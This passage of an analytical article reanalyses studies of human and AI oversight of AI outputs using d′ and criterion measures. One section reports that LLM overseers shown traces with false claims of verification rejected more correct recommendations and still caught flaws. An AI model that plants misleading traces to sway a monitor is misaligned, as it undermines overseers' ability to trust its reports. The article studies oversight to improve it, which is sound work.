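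Where the verdict was right, every format improved accuracy except the debate and the search results alone. Evidence raised it from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, raters with evidence were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that was not significant. Evidence was therefore the only format that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right and about 45% when it was wrong. (The 45% follows from the other figures, since 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% = 69.8%.)

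The debate made no significant difference in either case, and raters who saw it were significantly less accurate than those who saw evidence. They had about twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have disengaged, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better debate would work.

When raters score below 100% on cases where the AI is right, Bridgers takes this as a sign that they trust it too little. That standard doesn't compare them with people working without AI. People who saw no AI output fell 28.7 points short of 100%, so a shortfall among assisted raters may mostly reflect how hard the sentences are to check.

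### Discrimination and criterion in three groups

Accuracy with right and wrong verdicts gives the advice-level hit and false-alarm rates, and so d′ and c.

| What raters saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 38.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 36.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | 55% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

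The unaided raters saw no AI advice, so their c of −0.13 can't measure willingness to follow it. Their c is below zero because the sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people.

Compared with this baseline, evidence raised d′ by 0.32 and lowered c by 0.09. The fuller output raised d′ by only 0.10 and lowered c by 0.47. So evidence mainly improved discrimination, while adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made people more inclined to agree with the AI.

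We can check the second half of that by considering what else would have led people to share 55% of the AI's mistakes. If unaided raters had kept their d′ of 0.85 and only lowered their criterion, they would also have matched 84% of the AI's correct verdicts. If they had instead copied the AI on a random share of sentences, they would have matched 79%. The actual figure was 86%, close to the figure for a pure change in criterion and clearly better than the one for random copying.

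A proper confidence interval would require the individual ratings. Judging from the standard errors in the published regressions, the standard error of a difference between two groups is very roughly 0.15 for d′ and about half that for c. The improvement in d′ from evidence could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about 0.6. The change in c with the fuller output is well established and lies somewhere between −0.3 and −0.6. The difference in d′ between the two assisted groups is only 0.22, which could be due to chance.

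### Whether raters followed the verdict too often

Jain and colleagues say the fuller output caused over-reliance, and by their definition it did. Whether the raters would have done better to follow the AI less is a separate question, which depends on the best criterion, c*. If both kinds of error are equally bad and 60.5% of the AI's verdicts are right, β* is 0.395/0.605, or 0.65. With a d′ of 0.95, the best criterion is then −0.45. The raters' criterion of −0.60 was slightly too lenient, and moving it to −0.45 would have raised their accuracy from 69.8% to 70.0%.

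Even that small error may be an artefact of which sentences the analysis covers. The raters saw the 280 mixed in with 331 others, and the 611 together were all the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. If the AI's accuracy on the other 331 was close to its stated confidence, it was right on about 65% of the 611. A rater who couldn't see the confidence score had no direct way to tell which sentences were doubtful. At 65%, the best single criterion for all 611 is about −0.63, almost exactly the one the raters used. Nobody had told them how often the AI was right, so the match may have been luck.

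Judged on accuracy alone, then, the shift was not a mistake. The fuller output led to lower accuracy than evidence did because the people who saw it were, as far as the estimates show, less able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would have barely improved their accuracy.

The answer changes if accepting a false sentence is, say, twice as bad as rejecting a true one. Assuming that "accurate" and "inaccurate" verdicts are equally reliable and equally easy to judge, the best criterion after an "accurate" verdict is +0.28, and the rater should follow 58% of these verdicts when they are correct and 22% when they are wrong. After an "inaccurate" verdict, the best criterion is −1.17, and the rater should follow 95% of the correct verdicts and 76% of the wrong ones. The observed rate of 55% is an average over both kinds of verdict. People were behaving sensibly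 if they mostly followed the AI when it wrongly rejected true sentences, but doing harm if they mostly followed it when it wrongly accepted false ones.

Shared mistakes also make people less useful to a hybrid system, which already has the AI's verdict and needs them to supply something it lacks. Majority voting works best when raters make different mistakes, and people who all defer to one verdict will tend to make the same ones. In a later wave of the study, with the best confidence threshold for each method, voting raised the hybrid system's accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% when raters saw evidence, from 89.3% to 89.7% when they saw the fuller output, and from 89.0% to 89.2% when they saw the confidence score as well. These differences are small and the researchers did not test them against each other, but they are in the expected direction.

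### What else could explain the gain from evidence

A rise in advice-level d′ shows that people's answers better distinguished the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. It doesn't prove that people got better at recognising false sentences, because the averages combine accurate and inaccurate sentences. Suppose three-quarters of the sentences are accurate, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong, and a rater accepts 70% of the accurate sentences and rejects 60% of the inaccurate ones. Reading supporting quotations then makes the rater readier to accept every sentence, without changing item-level d′. The rater now accepts 80% of the accurate sentences and rejects 47% of the inaccurate ones. Overall accuracy rises from 67.5% to about 72%, and advice-level d′ rises by 0.25, which is most of the gain that evidence produced. The real share of accurate sentences among the 280 may be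 quite different, but this explanation has to be ruled out before crediting evidence with better fact-checking.

The scoring allows another explanation. Raters could answer "can't confidently assess", and the researchers counted this as an error. If evidence led raters to give a verdict when they would otherwise have given up, their accuracy would rise whether the AI was right or wrong, even if they were only guessing. Because of this scoring, some of the 55% of errors in the last row of the table may have come from raters who reached no verdict.

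The criterion also means something different in the evidence group, because those raters never saw the verdict. Their c of −0.23 describes how often their answers matched the hidden verdict. It still depends on the AI, since the quotations came from a fact-check that had reached that verdict, and they may have pointed towards it. But Jain and colleagues note that the evidence may be sound even where the final verdict is wrong. A rater who relies on it in those cases is using good advice that the analysis has labelled as bad.

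All three d′ values are probably somewhat too low. The reference labels are the majority judgment of three specially trained raters, who are most likely to make mistakes on difficult sentences like these. If a random tenth of the labels were wrong, the true d′ would be about 1.1 for unaided raters and 1.55 for those with evidence. Pooling raters with different criteria also lowers d′, and the effect may be largest in the group that saw a verdict, if some raters copied the verdict and others ignored it. If the criteria in that group had a standard deviation of 0.5, its d′ would be 1.07 instead of 0.95, which would close about half of the gap between it and the group with evidence.

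Raters also took longer with every kind of assistance than when working alone, and much longer with evidence. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time they spent on each sentence.

### Paying for accuracy

The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for anyone who made at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. They expected this to reduce over-reliance, as earlier research had found, but overall accuracy did not change significantly in any of the three. It went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unaided raters, from 73.3% to 72.4% with evidence, and from 69.8% to 67.1% with evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Raters who saw the verdict were still much less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

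The best-criterion calculation helps explain why. A bonus for accuracy rewards people for placing their criterion at c*, and those who saw the verdict were already close to it. They had no financial reason to follow fewer wrong verdicts if that meant rejecting more correct ones. The bonus would have to penalise one kind of error more than the other to change the balance between these errors.

With the bonus, unaided raters improved on the sentences the AI got wrong, from about 61% to 67% (p = .049). Combined with their overall accuracy, this implies that they were right about 70% of the time where the AI was right, slightly less than without the bonus. Their d′ was therefore about 0.97, and c was close to zero. They shared fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is useful in a hybrid system even though their overall accuracy barely changed. This also left less room for evidence to help. Its advantage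 over working alone was 3.5 points with the bonus, which was not significant, compared with 6 points without it. The two assisted bonus groups did their ratings a week after the others, so something other than the money may have affected them.

### Raters with more practice

The benefit of evidence did not last. To collect enough ratings for majority voting, the researchers first reran the evidence condition with 264 people, and anyone from the earlier experiments could take part. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%. The hybrid system reached 91.3% with these votes, significantly more than the 89.3% it had achieved with unaided votes. But the unaided votes came from the first experiment, when raters had less practice.

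A further wave had about 470 participants in each of four conditions. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the hybrid system with unaided votes now reached 90.3%. So practice may account for around half of the two-point gain that had seemed to come from evidence. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. The full output with the confidence score reduced accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Without the score, the full output made no significant difference.

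The published averages for this wave don't give accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts, but the size of the drop helps distinguish a loss of discrimination from a shift in bias. Suppose unaided raters were equally accurate on right and wrong verdicts, so that their d′ was 1.29 and their c was zero. If the full output had only made them readier to agree, a moderate shift would have raised their accuracy slightly. For accuracy to fall to 70.0%, c would have had to reach about −1.2, and they would have followed 71% of the wrong verdicts. A more believable explanation is that they copied the AI on around 30% of the sentences without much regard to whether it was right. That would also give 70.0% accuracy, but they would have followed 48% of the wrong verdicts and their d′ would have fallen to 0.96. If so, the same format that mostly changed the criterion of less practised raters reduced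 the discrimination of practised ones, who had more ability to begin with and so lost more of it by deferring.

### Two follow-up studies

Rishub Jain has since led two studies of other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the fact-checking study's definition, because accuracy didn't fall where the AI was wrong. A gap between the two results is to be expected, since an assistant helps more when it offers the right answer.

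Shi and colleagues' results fit the definition. On items where the AI was wrong, committees of three were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% with a list of candidate answers. With the assistant that broke tasks into parts, their accuracy on these items fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Where the AI was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the assistant. The study did not randomly assign people to these conditions, and the AI answers used to sort the items were not necessarily the ones people saw.

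Unlike the fact-checking results, neither set of figures can be converted into d′ and c, because many questions had more than two possible answers and a person who got one wrong had not necessarily agreed with the AI. The researchers would need to count how often people gave the *same* wrong answer as the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that showing evidence without a verdict is a promising starting point, but the support they cite is the earlier fact-checking result, which disappeared once raters had more practice.

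### The data that would settle it

The individual ratings from the fact-checking study should already contain most of the missing information. For each condition, an analyst needs four rejection rates, one for each combination of the AI's verdict and the reference label. The analyst can use these rates to calculate item-level d′ and see whether evidence made people better at spotting false sentences or only more willing to accept any sentence. The rates would also show whether people followed the AI more when it wrongly accepted a sentence or when it wrongly rejected one. The analyst should count "Can't confidently assess" responses separately.

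Raters also stated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. Together, the answer and the confidence rating give an eight-point scale from "certainly accurate" to "certainly inaccurate", which is enough to draw an ROC curve for each condition and check whether d′ is the right measure. In the later wave, accuracy dropped among practised raters who saw the full output. The size of the drop suggests that their discrimination got worse, and the same analysis would show whether it did.

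## What studies that measured both quantities have found

In the fact-checking study, showing people evidence mainly raised d′, while adding a verdict mainly lowered c. A few other studies have measured both quantities or published the rates needed to calculate them. The criterion clearly moved in most of them. The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is usually weaker, because few of these studies could have detected a moderate change in d′.

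### Verdicts that shift people's criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. The signal was the theme's presence, so this is an item-level analysis, and a lower c means a greater readiness to say "present". The assistant's outputs came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. One group worked without AI, three saw a recommendation in some form, and the fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

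| What people saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss it. The criterion also fell between the practice trials and the test in the groups that saw a plain recommendation or one with an explanation.

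The study provides weaker evidence about discrimination than about bias. Each person had ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. If five of the ten test sets contained the theme, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.8 for someone with a hit rate of .70 and a false-alarm rate of .30. Averaging over some 58 people per group removes most of that noise. But the standard errors for the changes in c were 0.06, and those for d′ are usually about twice as large, so a change of 0.2 in d′ could easily have gone undetected. Also, the shift of −0.09 in the group without a recommendation is not clearly different from zero or from the shift of −0.19 in the group that saw a plain recommendation.

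The criterion may also have fallen without any change in how much evidence people required. In Benk and Miller's model, the baseline criterion is 1.16, which indicates a strong reluctance to say "present". A person with a hit rate of .25 and a false-alarm rate of .05 would have that criterion. If this person copied the assistant on a random tenth of the sets, the criterion would fall by 0.17 and d′ by only 0.07. Copying on a fifth of the sets would lower the criterion by 0.31 and d′ by 0.10. Occasional copying could therefore have produced shifts of the size Benk and Miller found while reducing discrimination too little for the study to detect.

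Whether the shift was harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. If half of the sets contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and the recommendations moved people towards it. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst looking for a suspect, for whom a false match is much worse than a missed one. For that analyst, a lower criterion could well be a mistake.

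They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. But knowledgeable people could have the same average criterion as everyone else and still move it less when they see a recommendation. Testing the conclusion would require checking whether the effect of the recommendation on c depended on knowledge. The participants were also lay people with more or less knowledge of word puzzles, not professionals.

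Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, provide a cleaner test, because the labels they showed volunteers contained no information. They asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed 343 volunteers' answers to 12 difficult pairs. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair had the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

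| Label | "Same" when it was the same person | "Same" when it was not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the criterion by about 0.11 in either direction. The intervals for d′ overlap, but d′ could still have dropped modestly after a "same" label. Howard and colleagues got better evidence by using the volunteers' answers on a seven-point certainty scale to draw a full ROC curve for each condition. The areas under the curves differed by less than 0.02, equivalent to roughly 0.1 in d′.

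Earlier researchers had found that accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with incorrect ones, and had suggested that such labels harm people's judgement by drawing attention away from the faces. But grouping answers by whether the label was correct makes a shift in criterion look like a change in ability, as it could with Kunar's mammograms. The hit rate was 72% and the false-alarm rate 17% with correct labels (d′ = 1.54), compared with 66% and 25% with incorrect labels (d′ = 1.09). Grouping the same answers by the label people saw gives closer d′ values of 1.24 and 1.38.

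The volunteers' stated trust did not predict how they used the labels. Beforehand, 18% said they did not trust a human to identify a person and 8% said they did not trust a computer to do so, but labels from the two sources had almost identical effects. The effects were also fairly small, since the average answer differed by 0.39 of a step on the response scale between the two labels. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step, which is true near the middle of the scale.

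### Accurate aids raise d′, but by less than they could

Shifting the criterion towards an informative verdict raises item-level d′, as it did for Meyer and Kuchar's ideal rater, even if the rater doesn't see the cases any better. So a finding that d′ rose with an aid is of limited interest until someone works out how far it could have risen.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. Across three experiments, just over 100 participants judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3. The researchers told participants how accurate the aid was, and participants learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

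The aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average, from about 2.2 to 2.7. The table compares that result with what people would have achieved by following various strategies.

| Strategy | d′ compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Weigh one's own evidence and the aid's evidence in the best proportions | 1.00 higher |
| Use the best pair of thresholds, one after each verdict | 0.69 higher |
| Always go with whichever is better, oneself or the aid | 0.29 higher |
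| Follow the aid at random 93% of the time | 0.11 higher |
| Toss a coin whenever one disagrees with the aid | 0.27 lower |

For almost everyone the aid was the better judge, so the third row means that people would have done better to copy it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, repeats Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for the second row,

$$d'_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{rater}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}} - 0.3\,d'_{\text{rater}}\,d'_{\text{aid}}}.$$

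With a d′ of 2.2 for the rater and 3 for the aid, the best attainable d′ for the two together is about 3.4. People therefore achieved a little under half of the gain that the aid's verdicts made possible.

The criterion explains much of the shortfall. After the aid reported a signal, people's average criterion was −0.54, while the best value was −1.19. After it reported no signal, their average was +0.60, while the best value was +1.19. People shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

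Bartlett and McCarley could not tell from these data whether people shifted a threshold on every trial. A model in which people defer to the aid on some trials and ignore it on others fitted about equally well. On easy cases, someone who only shifts a threshold will still overrule a mistaken aid, while someone who defers will not. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, therefore varied the difficulty of a numerical task to separate the explanations. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their threshold too little and sometimes defer outright. That makes the copying explanation of Benk and Miller's result more believable.

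In two of Bartlett and McCarley's three dot experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence as well as a verdict. Participants could have used this number to raise d′ considerably further, but they gained no more than those in the experiment that showed only the verdict. Li and Steyvers's participants did make good use of the AI's confidence when judging coloured dots. The format may be one reason for the difference, since Bartlett and McCarley's aid displayed something like "Orange 2.14", and participants knew only that higher numbers meant stronger evidence.

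Later work suggests that the inefficiency is common. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of only 0.5, so it can add little for anyone who is reasonably good at the task. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Sluggish criteria would produce this pattern, because the optimal gap between the two thresholds widens as an aid improves.

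*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) applied the same comparison to five experiments in which people matched faces with the help of a recognition system. The assisted participants consistently did worse than the system alone, and their results were closest to those of the least efficient strategies.

### Resistance to advice in ten datasets

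Berger and colleagues compared two ways of using an AI across ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by people judging skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the likelihood of rearrest. In the usual way, a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, which they call a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

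The difference comes from the cases where the first person disagreed with the AI. People who received advice adopted it in 34% of these cases when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Treating these percentages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a discrimination (d′) of 0.43 and a bias (c) of +0.63 for people who received advice, compared with 0.48 and −0.31 for the second person.

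In their abstract, Berger and colleagues say the tree does better because people can't discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice. In the body of the paper, they add that people also rely on advice too little. By these estimates, relying too little accounts for nearly all of the tree's advantage, since the two arrangements differ by 0.05 in d′ and by 0.94 in c. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right and the first person wrong in about 210, and the reverse is true in about 130.

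| Who decides the 340 disagreements | Follows correct AI | Follows wrong AI | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who received advice (d′ 0.43, c +0.63) | 34% | 20% | 175 |
| Same person with the second person's d′ | 35% | 19% | 178 |
| Same person with the second person's c | 70% | 54% | 207 |
| Independent second person (d′ 0.48, c −0.31) | 71% | 53% | 210 |
| Person who received advice, with the best c (−1.12) | 91% | 82% | 215 |
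| Anyone who always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 210 |

Changing only the criterion closes about nine-tenths of the gap, compared with less than a tenth for changing only d′. People who received advice would have done slightly better than the tree if they had used the best criterion, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad. On these averages, the tree does no better than following the AI in every disagreement.

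The AI was right in 210 of the 340 cases (about 62%) in which the first person had already reached the opposite conclusion before receiving its advice. A first person who knew that figure and had only weak evidence about which cases the AI had got wrong should usually have switched. The first person may have had a good reason for disagreeing that the second person never considered, but the 62% figure already covers only cases of disagreement.

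Berger and colleagues' explanation is partly correct. At a criterion of +0.63, people who received advice could also have matched the tree through better discrimination, though their d′ would have had to rise from 0.43, which is very low, to about 1.05. Perfect discrimination would beat any arrangement in the table. But low discrimination doesn't explain why the independent second person did better, since that person's d′ was almost as low.

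These estimates are rough because they come from rates averaged over ten quite different datasets. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to estimate switching from separate groups, with a method that makes people look more reluctant to switch than they were.

The balance also varied between datasets. For deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, and Berger and colleagues note that accepting more advice would alone have been enough to match or beat the tree. For book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. The criterion was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped. In 16 further conditions where the AI explained its answers, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in either quantity.

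Although the tree was more accurate overall, it was 17 percentage points less accurate than people working alone when the AI was wrong. Compared with people who received advice, the second person adopts about 78 more correct AI answers per 1,000 cases, but also about 43 more wrong ones. If following wrong advice is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the reluctant advice-takers are the better choice. An organisation that wants people to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore reject an arrangement that is more accurate in all ten datasets.

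### AI raters that read an account of the work

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, often giving the checking model a written account of how the first model reached its answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested whether such an account, a *procedural trace*, makes the checking model more likely to accept wrong answers. They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The checking model sees four restaurants, seven review excerpts, and an assistant's recommendation, which either meets every requirement or violates exactly one. It then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

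Every trace gave arguments for the recommendation. The concise one listed four steps, and the detailed one covered each requirement and stated that it was satisfied. The last version added a specific claim to have double-checked one requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was flawed. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements. The table pools the five models' results from the condition without labels.

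| Trace | Accuracy | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| With false claim of verification | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer traces in favour of a recommendation made the models more suspicious. They rejected more correct recommendations and still caught essentially every flaw. In 98% of those catches the model named the requirement that was violated, so it was not just rejecting everything. The traces did not make these models ignore the review that revealed the flaw, but that review was always on screen. Chen, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves open whether a trace could hide a flaw that is harder to find.

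The data are too close to the ceiling to support their further conclusion that d′ stayed flat and only the criterion moved. The published values of d′ and c imply that the models missed four of 285 flawed recommendations in the no-trace condition, three with the concise trace, and none with either of the longer traces. With no misses, the calculated d′ depends heavily on the log-linear correction. Adding 1 to each count instead of 0.5 would lower the d′ of 2.66 to about 2.45, and adding 0.25 would raise it to about 2.9.

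The true d′ could be lower or much higher. A model that rejected 60% of correct recommendations would have a 5% chance of catching all 285 flaws if its d′ were 2.05, and would almost certainly catch them all if its d′ were 4. Even this range is too narrow, because the 285 judgements cover only 19 tasks, each repeated three times by five models.

Pooling the figures also hides large differences between models. The next table gives the share of correct recommendations that each of the three more susceptible models rejected.

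| Model | No labels, no trace | No labels, false verification | Labels, no trace | Labels, false verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, false rejections rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but neither trend was significant. The five models differ in developer, size and training, so the experiment can't show what made these two more stable.

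For Qwen3-Next, the published criterion fell from −1.29 to −2.05 as the trace grew. Calculating d′ from these values and the model's false-rejection rates gives a fall from about 2.2 to 0.7, which would mean the model lost most of its discrimination. A more cautious reading is that its d′ is unknown, because it rejected nearly every recommendation, good or bad. It already rejected all the flawed ones, so its hit rate could not rise with its false-alarm rate. Testing it on flaws that models sometimes miss would show whether the trace affected d′.

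Labelling the excerpts reduced the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues treat this as undoing part of the criterion shift. Better discrimination is at least as natural an explanation, because a model that can't tell which restaurant a complaint is about lacks evidence that it needs. Not being able to tell which restaurant was meant made up about 60% of the reasons that models gave for false rejections without labels, and none of the reasons with labels. For Qwen3-Next with the longest trace, labels raised the calculated d′ from about 0.7 to 2.0, although the ceiling affects these figures too.

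Longer traces still increased false rejections when the excerpts had labels. About half of the remaining reasons were that no review confirmed some requirement. A model that rejects work because it is unproven, without any sign that it is wrong, is applying a demanding standard for acceptance, so the researchers' explanation in terms of the criterion is more convincing here. In most of the other reasons, the model cited evidence that it had mistakenly counted against the recommendation.

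The researchers also calculate when the extra suspicion would be worthwhile. If half of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, the detailed trace prevents about seven misses and causes about 105 more false rejections, so a miss would have to be 15 times as bad as a false rejection. But the seven misses are extrapolated from four actual ones, so this threshold could easily be half as high or several times higher.

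In the worst case, the model's confidence was little help in spotting wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, respectively, so a developer could send its less confident rejections to a person for review.

### What a model represents and what it answers

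A model's criterion can make it look unable to discriminate when it can. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI, so they all looked equally incapable from their yes-or-no answers, but their confidence ratings showed differences in discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 had an area under the ROC curve of .69 to .90, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.7 and 1.8. For GPT-5.4-mini the area was .20 to .34, so it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI-written ones. A different threshold would have made Opus 4.6 useful but would not have helped GPT-5.4-mini.

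Laubrock's main experiments examine where such failures arise in six open-weight models. Each model has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, also trained to act as an assistant. Laubrock measured discrimination both inside each model and in its answers. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, shows whether the information is present. The relative probability of the answers "human" and "AI" shows whether the model uses it. Because this second measure is graded, like a confidence rating, it gives a d′ that doesn't depend on the model's threshold.

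Every model contained information that distinguished human from AI writing. On the three sets of German texts, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for summaries of textbooks. The models' answers were mostly close to chance, and some were well below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles. A threshold can't produce a negative d′, because it applies to every text alike, so the model must have been treating signs of human writing as signs of AI writing, or the reverse.

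Post-training reduced discrimination in the answers, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), even though a probe could still find the information inside the model. Only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed the drop with all three wordings of the prompt.

Changing the base rate that models were told, by contrast, mainly affected the criterion. Laubrock told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. The criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.10 where the measures had room to change. Signal detection theory predicts this, since a base rate contains no information about any particular text. However, base models adjusted their criterion less than an ideal observer would, much like the people with sluggish criteria, and most post-trained models adjusted it more.

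Training could also raise discrimination. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", several base models gave poor answers even though probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly, and post-training corrected the answers. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became reversed on chat messages, where different features distinguish people from AI. A developer who measured d′ only on news articles would have thought that the model had learned to recognise AI writing in general.

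These models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and judging who wrote a text is a different task from judging whether it is accurate or safe. The result still matters for AI raters because a model can answer poorly for at least three reasons: it may lack the information, fail to use it, or use it with a badly placed threshold. The d′ of the answers distinguishes the third reason from the first two, and a probe helps to distinguish the first two from each other.

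### The pattern across studies

The table lists the main change in each study. Its rows are not on a common scale because the tasks and the meaning of "yes" differ between studies.

| Study | What changed | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benk and Miller | People saw a recommendation | Not significant | −0.19 to −0.34 |
| Howard and colleagues | People saw an uninformative label | −0.15 to −0.01 | 0.11 towards the label |
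| Bartlett and McCarley | People had an aid that was 93% accurate | +0.54 | About 0.6 towards the aid, half of the best shift |
| Berger and colleagues | An independent person replaced the advice-taker | +0.05 | −0.94 |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | AI raters read a detailed trace | Unknown because of the ceiling | About −0.65 |
| Laubrock | Models learned a base rate | About 0.10 in size | About 1.19 in size |
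| Laubrock | Models went through post-training | −0.34 | Not the main effect |

The criterion moved most clearly when raters received something that gave them little or no new information about the case, such as an uninformative label, a base rate, or an account of checks that somebody claimed to have made. The direction of the effect varied: recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present, traces made AI raters more reluctant to accept good work, and the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets followed advice less often than they should have for the best accuracy. These results don't support a general claim that assistance makes raters too trusting.

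Part of the pattern may arise because studies estimate c about twice as precisely as d′, so Benk and Miller's study could have missed a moderate change in d′. The traces study could not have measured an improvement in d′.

The clearest exceptions occurred when raters received information they lacked. Accurate aids raised item-level d′ in the dot experiments, though mostly by giving people a good verdict to rely on. Labels on the review excerpts probably helped AI raters tell good recommendations from bad. Quotations without a verdict also raised d′ among Jain and colleagues' less practised raters. Li and Steyvers may have found another exception. More informative confidence scores raised people's final accuracy to as much as 78% in their study. They reported accuracy rather than d′, but accepting more advice could not by itself have produced the whole gain, because always accepting it would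 have given only 66% accuracy.

Post-training is a different kind of exception, because it changed how models used information they already had. It lowered discrimination for one judgement and raised it for another, so a developer can't assume that an AI rater's d′ will stay the same after further training or on a different kind of text.

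## How an oversight evaluation should report its results

Jain and colleagues could have settled how evidence affected their raters by publishing four more rejection rates per condition. They already had the ratings, so this would have added only a few rows to a table.

### What to report, in order

1. Define the signal and the "yes" response, at both the item level and the advice level. The same ratings can show a gain at one level and a loss at the other, and the sign of c reverses if "yes" means objecting instead of agreeing.
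2. Give the raw counts for each condition, split by the AI's verdict and the correct answer. Readers can then calculate any metric they prefer and see which cells are nearly empty. Say how many raters and items the counts cover, and how you scored answers such as "can't tell".
3. Give the same counts for unaided raters on the same items. People and AI systems often find the same items hard, so some agreement with wrong advice would occur without any influence from the AI.
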